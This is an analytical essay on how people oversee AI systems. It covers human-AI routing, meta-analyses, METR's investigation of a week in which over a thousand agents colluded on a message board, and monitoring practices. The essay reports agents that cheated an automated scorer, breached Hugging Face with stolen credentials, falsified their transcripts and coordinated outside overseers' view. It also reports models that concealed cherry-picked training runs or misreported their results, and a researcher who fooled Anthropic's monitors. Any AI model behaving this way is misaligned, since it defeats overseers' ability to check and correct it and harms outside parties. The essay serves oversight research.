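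This time the two sides were nearly equal, with Anthropic's Sonnet right on 65.3% of items and committees of three people right on 62.5%. Sonnet was wrong and the committees were right on 12.7% of all items, so perfectly routing each item to one or the other would have reached 78.0% accuracy. Pairing people with either Sonnet or Google's Gemini also gave a higher maximum accuracy than pairing the two models, whose errors overlapped more.

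The researchers then tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, adjustment and human-AI pairing. Even with the routing rule that did best on the test items for each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below that of whichever side of the pairing did better alone. Some combinations helped, but an overseer would have had to know in advance which ones.

Assistance made people's judgements less useful for routing. In one version, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and without Sonnet's confidence, so that they would defer to it less. Their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but their accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. A second form of assistance, in which Gemini split up the task, raised overall accuracy to 64.5% but lowered accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong from 36.2% to 21.8%.

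Judged by overall accuracy alone, the second form of help was a success, but people caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes with it, so it failed if catching those mistakes was their job. The researchers did not treat the comparison as a controlled experiment, and they warn against reading the differences as effects of the assistance. Still, the same pattern appeared with verdicts at Google DeepMind and with the two suggested answers from GPT-5-mini.

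### What 106 earlier experiments found

These results fit broader research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

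In one of the experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People sorting pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than the AI alone. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

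This helps explain why routing succeeded at Google DeepMind. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision on every case. Routing instead gives people only some of the cases, after removing most of those on which the AI is better. On the 280 sentences that remained, people did better than the AI, as the bird-watchers did. Only three of the 106 experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (0.22), but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

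*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that the 106 experiments predate the leading language models and mostly used simpler classifiers. The objection is fair, but newer experiments show the same pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered 420 papers on generative AI, with AI agents doing the searching and reading. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, so individual entries may be wrong.

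### Better design or a shrinking gain

These results may mean that most experiments have combined people and AI badly, and that better design could do much more. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When people had explanations from the AI but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). It tended to do better when they had both (0.30), though the uncertainty range includes zero.

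No experiment in the set deliberately varied feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Feedback is a plausible explanation, because people can't learn when to distrust an assistant if they never find out when it was wrong. But feedback is difficult to provide in oversight, where the right answer is often what the overseer is trying to establish. Planted errors could supply some of it.

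The other reading is that the gain from a human check is disappearing as AI improves. This is partly arithmetic, because the gain can't be larger than the AI's error rate. If an assistant is right 98% of the time, a person can add at most two percentage points to its accuracy.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) add a theoretical argument in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their model, an AI's advice helps by giving a person information they lack, but it also does harm because the person counts some information twice. For example, a doctor might read a blood test, hear an AI's diagnosis based partly on the same test, and treat them as two separate reasons. In the model, if people don't get better at using AI, the AI alone eventually does best as it becomes more capable. If the person and the AI share most of their information, an assisted person is never the best choice.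 These results depend on the model's assumptions, and the practised raters at Google DeepMind show that people's skill isn't fixed.

The experiments don't yet show that the gain from a human check shrinks as assistants improve. The gain was 3.6 points at Google DeepMind and 0.4 points with GPT-5-mini, and the latest study found a loss of 0.3 points, but the three studies used different tasks, different people and different ways of measuring confidence. The opportunity was larger in the latest study (12.7%) than in the one before it (8.9%), although both sets of researchers had selected tasks on which AI still made mistakes. To measure a trend, somebody would have to give the same tasks to successive models and compare each with equally skilled people.

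The evidence points more clearly to the second condition for complementarity. People still caught errors that the AI made, but the routing rules mostly failed to find those errors, and several kinds of help made people less likely to catch them. Better design has been shown to help only in fact-checking, where the AI's confidence roughly tracked its accuracy and people could look things up. An overseer trying to spot deception has no good reason to use the AI's confidence to choose which transcripts a person reads.

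For other tasks, an overseer can find out whether a human check would help before building anything. They can take the cases on which the assistant is least confident, establish the right answers by a slower method, and compare the assistant with unassisted reviewers on those cases alone. The sample has to be fairly large. At Google DeepMind, an 11-point lead over 280 sentences was clearly more than chance, but the same lead over 50 sentences would not have been.

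## An investigation of AI agents carried out with AI agents

In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research tried to establish what more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents had done during one week in July. Researchers who test how well people check for errors usually know the right answers in advance, but here nobody did. AI agents did most of the reading for the investigators, and METR's report describes the mistakes the investigators' agents made and how people found them.

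OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, which tests whether an AI can break into software through a specified flaw. For an estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs, this is impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for other agents, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. The 1,200 or so agents on the main message board soon found a way to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they got by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about the scorer. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public.

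### Three people, six days

The investigators were Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, how they worked together and whether they hid their actions. The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or how training had produced the behaviour.

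Their two main sources were a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The message board had 1.2 million entries, but these came down to a little over 70,000 messages and files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. In *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) compares the length of the transcripts to 10,000 novels. If a novel takes eight hours to read, three people working 12-hour days could have read 27 of them in the time available.

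The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large teams of other agents. Much of the work consisted of sweeps, in which the investigators described a kind of behaviour, such as trying to warn a human, and the model read every transcript in sections. It listed any relevant entries in each section, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the others, went back to some of the transcripts, and wrote up its conclusions. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of transcripts.

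The work used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the agents could read, from 40 million tokens (words or parts of words) a minute to 400 million. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Their writing was often hard to follow, and they often failed to point out the most important findings. The investigators had little time to read the results of three of the twelve sweeps, so faster agents alone would not have helped much.

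### Missing data and charitable summaries

An analysis agent left out a large amount of data while making an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. A figure drawn from part of the data can look as finished as one drawn from all of it. A simple way to catch this is to compare the number of items in the figure with the number in the source.

Another agent described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators also asked an agent to search all the transcripts for anything interesting. Many of its claims did not hold up, though it found some real conflicts between agents.

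Other summaries were misleading in tone. One of the agents under investigation had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the investigators had asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the attacker had obtained approval from "the board", which was in fact the message board where the attacker's fellow agents were discussing how to cheat.

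METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The second review repeated the error, which is a known risk of asking the same model twice. Checking the quotations would not have exposed the error either, because the board really had given its approval. To catch it, someone had to know what the board was and ask whether its approval mattered.

Some results also depended on how the model interpreted the question. One sweep found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria and counted some other kinds of tampering, were around 50%. Both figures could be right, but a reader who sees only one needs to know which definition it used. In another case, the investigators found that a classifier could not reliably separate two types of message, so they combined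 the two in their graphs, giving up some detail that would have been unreliable.

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation". He wrote that the analysis agents were about as capable as the agents they were investigating, but this did not make the incident easy to understand. A single analysis agent could read only a tiny fraction of the material at once, and it may have had trouble getting useful work from the agents under it. Better instructions helped somewhat, but METR still thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

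### Checking passages and times

The investigators checked the most important claims by asking the analysis agents to set out their argument with evidence, and then reading the evidence themselves. This was slow because the passages made little sense out of context. In the first message on the main board, for example, an agent asked for an idea about "NO_CONSUMER", by which it meant that no other part of the target program used the output of the bug the agent was supposed to exploit.

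The investigators could not check everything they published. They added some anecdotes to the report after leaving OpenAI's premises, when they could no longer open the transcripts. In one, an agent considers sacrificing its own task to gather information for the others. METR notes that the analysis agent did not make clear whether it had confirmed that the sacrifice took place. This note is useful because readers then know to treat the anecdote as an unconfirmed lead.

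METR also labels some of its statistics this way. Analysis agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour to find out why they had joined. They classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they consider the line between the two most common motives blurred. The figure of 97 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although many passages of the agents' own reasoning also suggest these motives.

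The investigators tested their time estimates more thoroughly. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so it was hard to tell which agent had made a discovery first. Agents sometimes learned the real time, for instance by running a command that prints it. The investigators, with a lot of help from the analysis agents, wrote a program that found these moments and spaced the other entries evenly between them. If an agent saw 14:00 at entry 100 and 14:30 at entry 160, the program dated entry 120 to 14:10.

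To test the program, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, estimated each from its neighbours and compared the estimate with the known time. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the test mainly covered stretches where known times were close together, and even there the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

The investigators therefore asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the program had found in the transcript were right to within seconds, and the other ten, which were estimates, were right to within a few minutes. Twenty is a small sample, but the exact times came from OpenAI and not from the analysis agents, so they could have exposed a mistake in the agents' program.

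The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how OpenAI had put the data together. Like the investigators, the researchers had the impression that agents had rarely tried to hide from people. Their view is only partly independent, because OpenAI's staff had been studying transcripts from the same incident. Hugging Face provided a better outside check on one point, since it reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time.

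### Finding out what was missing

The most valuable check concerned the transcripts the investigators did not have. OpenAI had given them about 80 at first and about 200 more during the first visit. It had selected these transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Nobody knew what share of the agents' activity they covered.

On the second visit, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and had an analysis agent look for the transcript in which each was written. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the agent found the authors of only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample of messages about the attack. The transcripts seemed to cover roughly 30% of the activity, after allowing for authors the search had missed.

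| Transcripts searched | Messages traced | Author found |
|---|---|---|
| About 285, investigators' search | 15 about the attack | 3 (20%) |
| About 285, OpenAI's closer search | the same 15 | 6 (40%) |
| About 285, OpenAI's larger sample | about 300 about the attack | 25% |
| About 1,300, investigators' search | 100 of all kinds | 99 |

The test worked because the sample came from the board, a separate record of the same events that contained messages from agents whose transcripts were missing. A random sample of the transcripts could have shown whether the analysis agents had summarised them correctly, but it would have included only transcripts the investigators already had.

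An analysis agent did the tracing, and its most likely mistake, overlooking a message, was fairly safe. It did this at least three times in the first sample. Overlooking a message made the transcripts seem less complete than they were, which could lead people to ask for data they didn't need but would not give them false confidence. If the agent claimed to have found a message, a person could check that place in the transcript.

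After the first visit, the investigators had already asked OpenAI for broader data, but said they could work with what they had as long as their report described the gaps. OpenAI had chosen the second option because collecting more data would take time. Once its own test confirmed how much was missing, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. This time it had selected every ExploitGym transcript from that week that mentioned the main message board, a rule simple enough for an outsider to work out what the search would miss.

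The investigators drew another 100 messages. The analysis agent found the exact action that had produced each of 93 messages, and the probable author of six more. METR concludes that agents in the fuller set accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. That slightly overstates the evidence, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true figure of about 95%. Many transcripts were also missing short stretches, so METR estimates that the transcripts recorded a little over 90% of the activity. A separate estimate, based on how often agents' computers had reset and wiped recent records, gave a similar result.

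Before the investigators had the fuller set of data, they had seen agents issuing orders and vetoes but, as Cotra told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, did not know whether any of it worked or was just "weird play-acting". With the fuller set, they could follow a project from the agent that proposed it to those that carried it out. They also learned that PHASEONE, which they had taken for a stage of some project, usually referred to an agent that had organised hundreds of others. Greenblatt says they reached a decent understanding of several central events only on the last day. If they had published after the second visit, they would have warned about missing data but left out most of what they now consider important.

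The tracing could not reveal everything because agents also communicated outside the main board, and a sample from that board provides little information about agents that never used it. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages that agents exchanged through the same internal system, but METR did not investigate this figure carefully. Agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, and an early sweep for deception had missed these falsifications.

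### What a dishonest analyst could have hidden

METR acknowledges that the investigators had to defer substantially to the analysis agents and probably missed other errors. It also says the method offered no protection if the agents lied. Sol was a risky choice of analyst because 122 transcripts in the last batch were from its own runs. Cotra told Patel that if Sol had been trying to hide the most worrying material, the investigators would have found it very hard to tell.

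Critics made the same point more sharply. A commenter on the forum copy of METR's report wrote that the method might be fine for now but "would fail catastrophically" if the models really were scheming together. Sloan (2026), in *Slop-vestigation and the digital pantograph*, imagines a sneaky model that reports having read all 1.2 million messages and found nothing. Another commenter thought that a general leaning towards cooperation with other agents would be enough to distort an AI analyst's account, even if it didn't lie.

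The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied, though they are not confident that they would have noticed. The objection to the method is valid, but it affects some findings much more than others. A dishonest analyst could have hidden an event by leaving it off a list, but inventing one would have required a false quotation that people could check against the transcript. The existence of the message board and the attack is therefore well established, while claims that something rarely happened are much less secure.

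METR reports, for example, that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. It also reports that the sweep for agents that thought of alerting a human returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real. Both findings depend on the sweeps having missed little, and the falsified records show that a sweep could miss a lot without any dishonesty. The investigators sensibly read some randomly chosen stretches of transcript themselves, but METR doesn't report how often the sweeps had missed something there. Planting a few known examples would have let the investigators estimate how often the sweeps missed things through honest error.

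Forum readers also asked whether the investigators could have used Anthropic's Claude or a model with downloadable weights, and METR's report doesn't make this clear. Another developer's model would probably have made some of the same mistakes as Sol, but it would not have been reading about copies of itself.

METR says the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI in the time available. A larger team could not have read everything either, but it could have checked many more of the agents' claims and read the sweeps that went mostly unread. Albergotti concludes that using AI to counter AI "came up short". That seems too harsh, because the inquiry uncovered a conspiracy of 1,200 agents, though the AI could find it only after people noticed that most of the records were missing.

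Readers of the report can't open the transcripts and have to trust the three people who did. OpenAI keeps the transcripts and limited the published report to 30 word-for-word passages of the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private version had more than 100, and they paraphrased some of the rest. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important without the report noting it. METR also admits that it didn't want to discourage companies from allowing such inquiries and that this influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. One forum commenter argued that nobody should call the inquiry independent, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time.

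### Transcript analysis as routine work

Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by planning the analysis before anything goes wrong. In October 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an example, a study of 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests. AISI had more transcripts than METR but far less text, since many of its transcripts were dozens of pages long, while many of METR's ran to millions of tokens.

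The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was looking for particular problems, such as refusals, faults in the agents' tools and typical ways of failing. Its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that average pass rates can hide these problems. An agent that refuses a task and an agent that can't do it both score zero. If a tool was broken, the zero may not be evidence about the agent at all. Investigators can tell these cases apart by reading the transcript.

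An institute that runs its own tests also knows how many transcripts there should be, so it can count its files to see whether any are missing. METR's investigators instead had to trace messages to work out what was missing.

The practice has since become more standardised. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) provides ready-made scanners, programs that each search transcripts for one thing. One asks a language model whether the agent refused. The model explains its answer with message numbers, for instance that the agent refused at message 3 but continued at message 7, so a person can check it in a minute. Another detects when an agent calls a program that isn't installed. It searches the computer's output for a fixed error pattern and uses no language model.

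*Transect* (2026), a tool that the UK AI Security Institute announced in October, makes the same distinction. Its structural scanners extract information without a language model, and its judged scanners use one to make judgments. The judged scanners are off by default, which seems right because the user gets a plain record of what happened before reading a model's interpretation of it. Users can also spot-check the phases of a long run and the agents that the main agent delegated work to.

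Scanners that rely on a model's judgement still need testing. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) describes a scanner that checks whether a model's final answer follows from its written reasoning. The researchers instructed the scanner to separate ideas a model considered from those it settled on, since a model that weighs several options would otherwise seem to contradict itself. They tried three models as the scanner, then used one for all the transcripts so that differences between scanners would not be mistaken for differences between the models being tested. A fixed scanner may still favour models that resemble it.

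CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has used similar tools to find and fix cases of cheating in its own evaluations. It also worked with AISI and other evaluators on a paper about the practice.

Planned scanners are best at finding problems people already know about. A list of scanners written in June 2026 might well have included refusals and broken tools, but probably not agents that recruited others to sacrifice their own tasks. Sloan points out that someone who has a model read documents gets answers to their old questions but misses the new ones they would have come away with by reading. METR's investigators partly made up for this by reading many of the board's messages themselves and by changing their sweeps between visits. They added the sweep for falsified records only on the third visit, after they found an example while following up on an earlier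 sweep.

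## Whether the practices hold for more capable models

The checks that caught mistakes in METR's inquiry would have been familiar to a fact-checker. The investigators read the quoted passages, looked for messages in a separate record and tested a program on times they already knew. It is tempting to conclude that the same practices will go on working however capable models become. That conclusion depends on five premises:

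1. A false answer conflicts with something the overseer can reach outside the assistant.
2. Checking an answer is easier than producing it.
3. The checks do not share the assistant's blind spots.
4. The assistant does not shape its errors to pass the checks.
5. People have enough attention for the checking that remains.

If all five premises hold, people can catch the errors of an assistant that is much better at the task than they are. A reporter who could never have located the petrol station in Rome from a single frame can still compare the frame with a map. But a premise may hold for only some kinds of task, and some premises may become less true as models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

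### Claims about streets and claims about motives

Anyone with a map can tell when a chatbot names the wrong street. A better chatbot would make fewer of these errors, but they would be just as easy to catch.

Claims about a model's motives are harder to check. Suppose an assistant reports that an agent deleted a failing test because it misread an instruction, but the agent was actually hiding the failure. The command, the missing file and the agent's final message would be the same either way, so the overseer could confirm the deletion but not the reason for it.

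An agent's motives affect what it does, however, so an overseer can test for them by rerunning the agent with changed instructions. Suppose the agent deletes the test in 40 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when told that failing tests won't count against it. An agent that had misread the original instruction would have kept deleting the test about as often, so the assistant's explanation is probably wrong.

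This method can settle many disputes, but sometimes two motives would produce the same behaviour in every situation an overseer can safely create. An agent that wants to follow the rules and an agent that follows them only while people can stop it would both leave the test alone, and an overseer could tell them apart only in runs where nobody could stop the agent.

The model's written reasoning is another source of evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, found that the most advanced models relied on reasoning in ordinary language for hard tasks. Their design prevents them from carrying out long chains of sequential reasoning without writing them down. This written reasoning is therefore better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards. However, the model still writes it, and METR has also studied how misleading it can be.

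Overseers can't look up the answers to some questions. Xu and colleagues point out that deciding whether a model's behaviour fits what people intended requires human judgement, especially in unfamiliar situations where an AI can't reliably work out what people want. This is a reason to involve people even when they are less accurate than the assistant on factual questions, but it doesn't help them find the assistant's factual errors.

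### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematical proof is the most favourable case for the claim that checking is easier than producing. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI models can write a proof so precisely that a small core program can check every step. The program applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so a more capable author can't get an invalid proof past it unless the program itself has a fault. An AI might search for weeks and produce a proof that no mathematician could follow, and the program could still check it.

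A person still has to confirm that the AI proved the right statement. Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a customer spend more than the account holds. The AI translates this as "the balance after any payment is at least zero" and proves it. But if it has defined balances as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the statement is true whatever the software does, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. An account with 3 pounds that pays out 5 has a balance of 0, so the proof is valid even though the software may still let customers overspend.

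An AI could also prove a statement from assumptions that contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. The reader should check the assumptions in the statement and have Lean list the axioms the proof uses. That list also shows whether the author left any step unproved.

With Lean, a person has to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, instead of the whole proof. Many mathematicians can confirm that the statement of a famous theorem is right, but writing the right statement for "this software is secure" may be most of the work.

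### Research that people have to read closely

Open-ended research is much harder to check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a better way of training a model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a human technique from a recent paper that neither model had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Fable 5 achieved none, though it reported an improvement.

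Both models, Fable 5 and Sol, repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

Suppose a method does nothing, and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. On average, a single run will show no gain, but the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the true score. Someone who suspects that a reported gain was picked this way can run the method again, and the gain will usually disappear. That check takes far less work than the original research, so the premise holds for this part of the work, provided somebody thinks to do it.

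Judging novelty took more knowledge, because the write-ups described the new methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. A reader would have needed to know the field or read the models' reasoning in the transcripts, which showed where the ideas came from. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes the research much less useful.

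The problem persisted in newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly recreating the human technique, which it had probably seen in training. It did not mention the technique or indicate that its method was based on earlier work.

Epoch AI found similar faults when it tried AI on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. In one pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Anyone who opened the blank answers could have found the mistake quickly, but a reader of the summary had no reason to open them. A follow-up the next month, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real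 work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capability, met Epoch's standard.

Epoch has dropped one task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. A chart is also easy to compare with its data. METR found the same pattern on a larger scale. Agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding existing programs or finding security flaws, but they were significantly weaker at strategic judgement.

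So far, models have advanced furthest where their work is easiest to check, probably because an easy check also makes a good training signal. That is reassuring for programs and proofs, but it also means that the errors left for people to catch are increasingly errors of judgement, which have no easy check.

### What independence requires as models converge

Suppose an assistant and a second model are each wrong on a share *e* of yes-or-no questions, and their errors have a correlation of *r*. The second model catches a share

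(1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)

of the assistant's errors. If both are wrong 10% of the time and *r* is 0.5, the second model catches 45%. If both improve until they are wrong only 1% of the time, it still catches only 49.5%. As models become more accurate, the value of the second opinion depends almost entirely on *r*. To catch 90% of the errors at that level of accuracy, *r* would have to be about 0.09 or lower, far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among three leading judges.

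Shared errors still become rarer in this example, where both models are wrong on 5.5% of questions at first and on about 0.5% later. The lower rate may be good enough for grading ordinary answers. It is much less reassuring if the remaining errors have a common cause, such as accepting whatever an agent writes about its own actions, because both models may then miss every case of one kind.

People can still make different errors from an AI's. Xu and colleagues tested both on a set of transcripts in which some agents were secretly sabotaging their tasks. People noticed warning signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. But the majority answer from people was right on 42% of these transcripts, compared with 58% for the AI.

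The premise therefore can't rest on adding models or people. It requires at least one check that would fail for a different reason, such as a log the agent can't edit. Such logs will stay independent as models become more alike, provided more capable agents don't learn to tamper with them.

### Training that rewards convincing errors

A chatbot that names the wrong street is guessing, not choosing a street that will pass a check against the map. But training can make errors harder to catch, even without any intent to deceive, if it removes the ones people notice and leaves the rest.

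Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tried to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually has three steps: people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then trains to earn high predicted ratings. The researchers used small models, with about 7 billion parameters. Freelancers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long story, and students had ten minutes to judge each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

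| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but they became better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. Their incorrect programs became harder to read and sometimes passed every test the students wrote.

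This result now looks much weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models had never seen the stories. In 86% to 88% of the examples, the model in training saw too short an extract to work out the answer. So it had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right.

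Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using a newer base model and giving both models enough of the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer seemed to be exploiting the reward. They did not repeat the human judgements or retrain the programming model, so they have not directly refuted those results. The original study's first author told them that the missing story was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't had the full story either.

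The study is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces convincing errors. Its set-up does resemble judging a far more capable model, because no source of reward could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. But the effect was fragile even there. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the missing information again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, yet the signs of exploitation did not return. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that the risk is plausible for future models.

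### Models that recognise a test

A model can also get past a check by noticing it. In its review of incidents up to spring 2026, METR counts among deceptive behaviours both "unwanted metagaming", which is reasoning about the test itself instead of the task, and choosing methods that reduce the risk of getting caught. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. The agents in the July incident went further and spent days trying to fool the scorer.

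If a model can recognise tests, the results can be misleading however many tests are run. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.2%. By the rule of three, 3,000 tests without a failure would normally put an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. But if the model recognised 90% of them, only the other 300 provided any information, and the bound is about 1%. Testers don't know how many tests the model recognised, and if it recognised them all, they would learn nothing by running more.

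One reasonable response is for overseers to study ordinary work instead of tests, since an agent can't tell while working that somebody will later decide to read its log. When METR assessed the models' motives, it similarly gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and benchmarks of bad behaviour, and considered incidents and the incentives in companies' training methods.

The other protection is to monitor the model's reasoning. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches the company's agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to fool monitors that read their reasoning,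 because they need to write out their plans. This protection would weaken if models learned to control what they wrote or to plan without writing.

### Ten failures in 100,000 runs

Finding rare failures by reading ordinary work takes a lot of attention. Suppose a company's agents complete 100,000 runs and one in 10,000 fails seriously, which makes ten serious failures. Suppose also that a person can read each run in ten minutes, which is optimistic for long runs, and recognises every failure they see.

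| What the person reads | Runs | Hours | Failures found on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample of 300 | 300 | 50 | 0.03 |
| A random sample of 3,000 | 3,000 | 500 | 0.3 |
| Everything | 100,000 | 16,667 | 10 |
| Runs flagged by a monitor that flags 1% of harmless runs | 1,009 | 168 | 9 |
| Runs flagged by a monitor that flags 0.1% of harmless runs | 109 | 18 | 9 |

The last two rows assume that an AI monitor catches nine of the ten failures. A random sample of 300 runs has only a 3% chance of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the person would have to read about 26,000 runs. That would take more than two years of full-time work, and the person would still find only two or three of the ten failures on average.

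The monitor makes the work possible, and a better one makes it fairly quick. But with the first monitor, only one flag in 112 is a real failure, and a reviewer who has cleared a hundred false alarms in a row may well miss the next real one. If reviewers recognise only 60% of the failures they review, they find about five of the ten.

People also can't easily confirm that the monitor catches nine out of ten failures. The one it missed is among nearly 99,000 unflagged runs, and a random sample of 1,000 of those has a 1% chance of including it. People can plant failures to measure how many the monitor catches, but it might recognise planted failures more easily than real ones. They can therefore have enough attention to review the flagged runs but not enough to establish that the monitor flagged every failure.

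### Debate between two assistants

People can use their attention better by having a second AI point out where the first may be wrong. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge chooses between them. The judge doesn't have to find the flaw in a false argument, because the opponent has a reason to point it out. Recchia and colleagues note that debate works only if true arguments are systematically more persuasive to the judge.

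Researchers have often compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. In consultancy, judges become less accurate as the adviser gets more persuasive. Suppose a judge agrees with an adviser 80% of the time when the adviser is right and 40% when the adviser is wrong. The judge is right on 70% of questions. If a more persuasive adviser raises those figures to 95% and 75%, the judge is right on only 60%. According to Recchia and colleagues, a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive together, so some of the effect should cancel out.

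But beating consultancy is a low standard, because always agreeing with the adviser gives only 50% accuracy. A real assistant is usually right, and the judge knows it. Some researchers therefore use open consultancy, in which the model argues for the answer it chose. Recchia and colleagues report that even this simple method was hard to beat reliably, both in their own work and in a broad 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues that used weaker AI models as judges.

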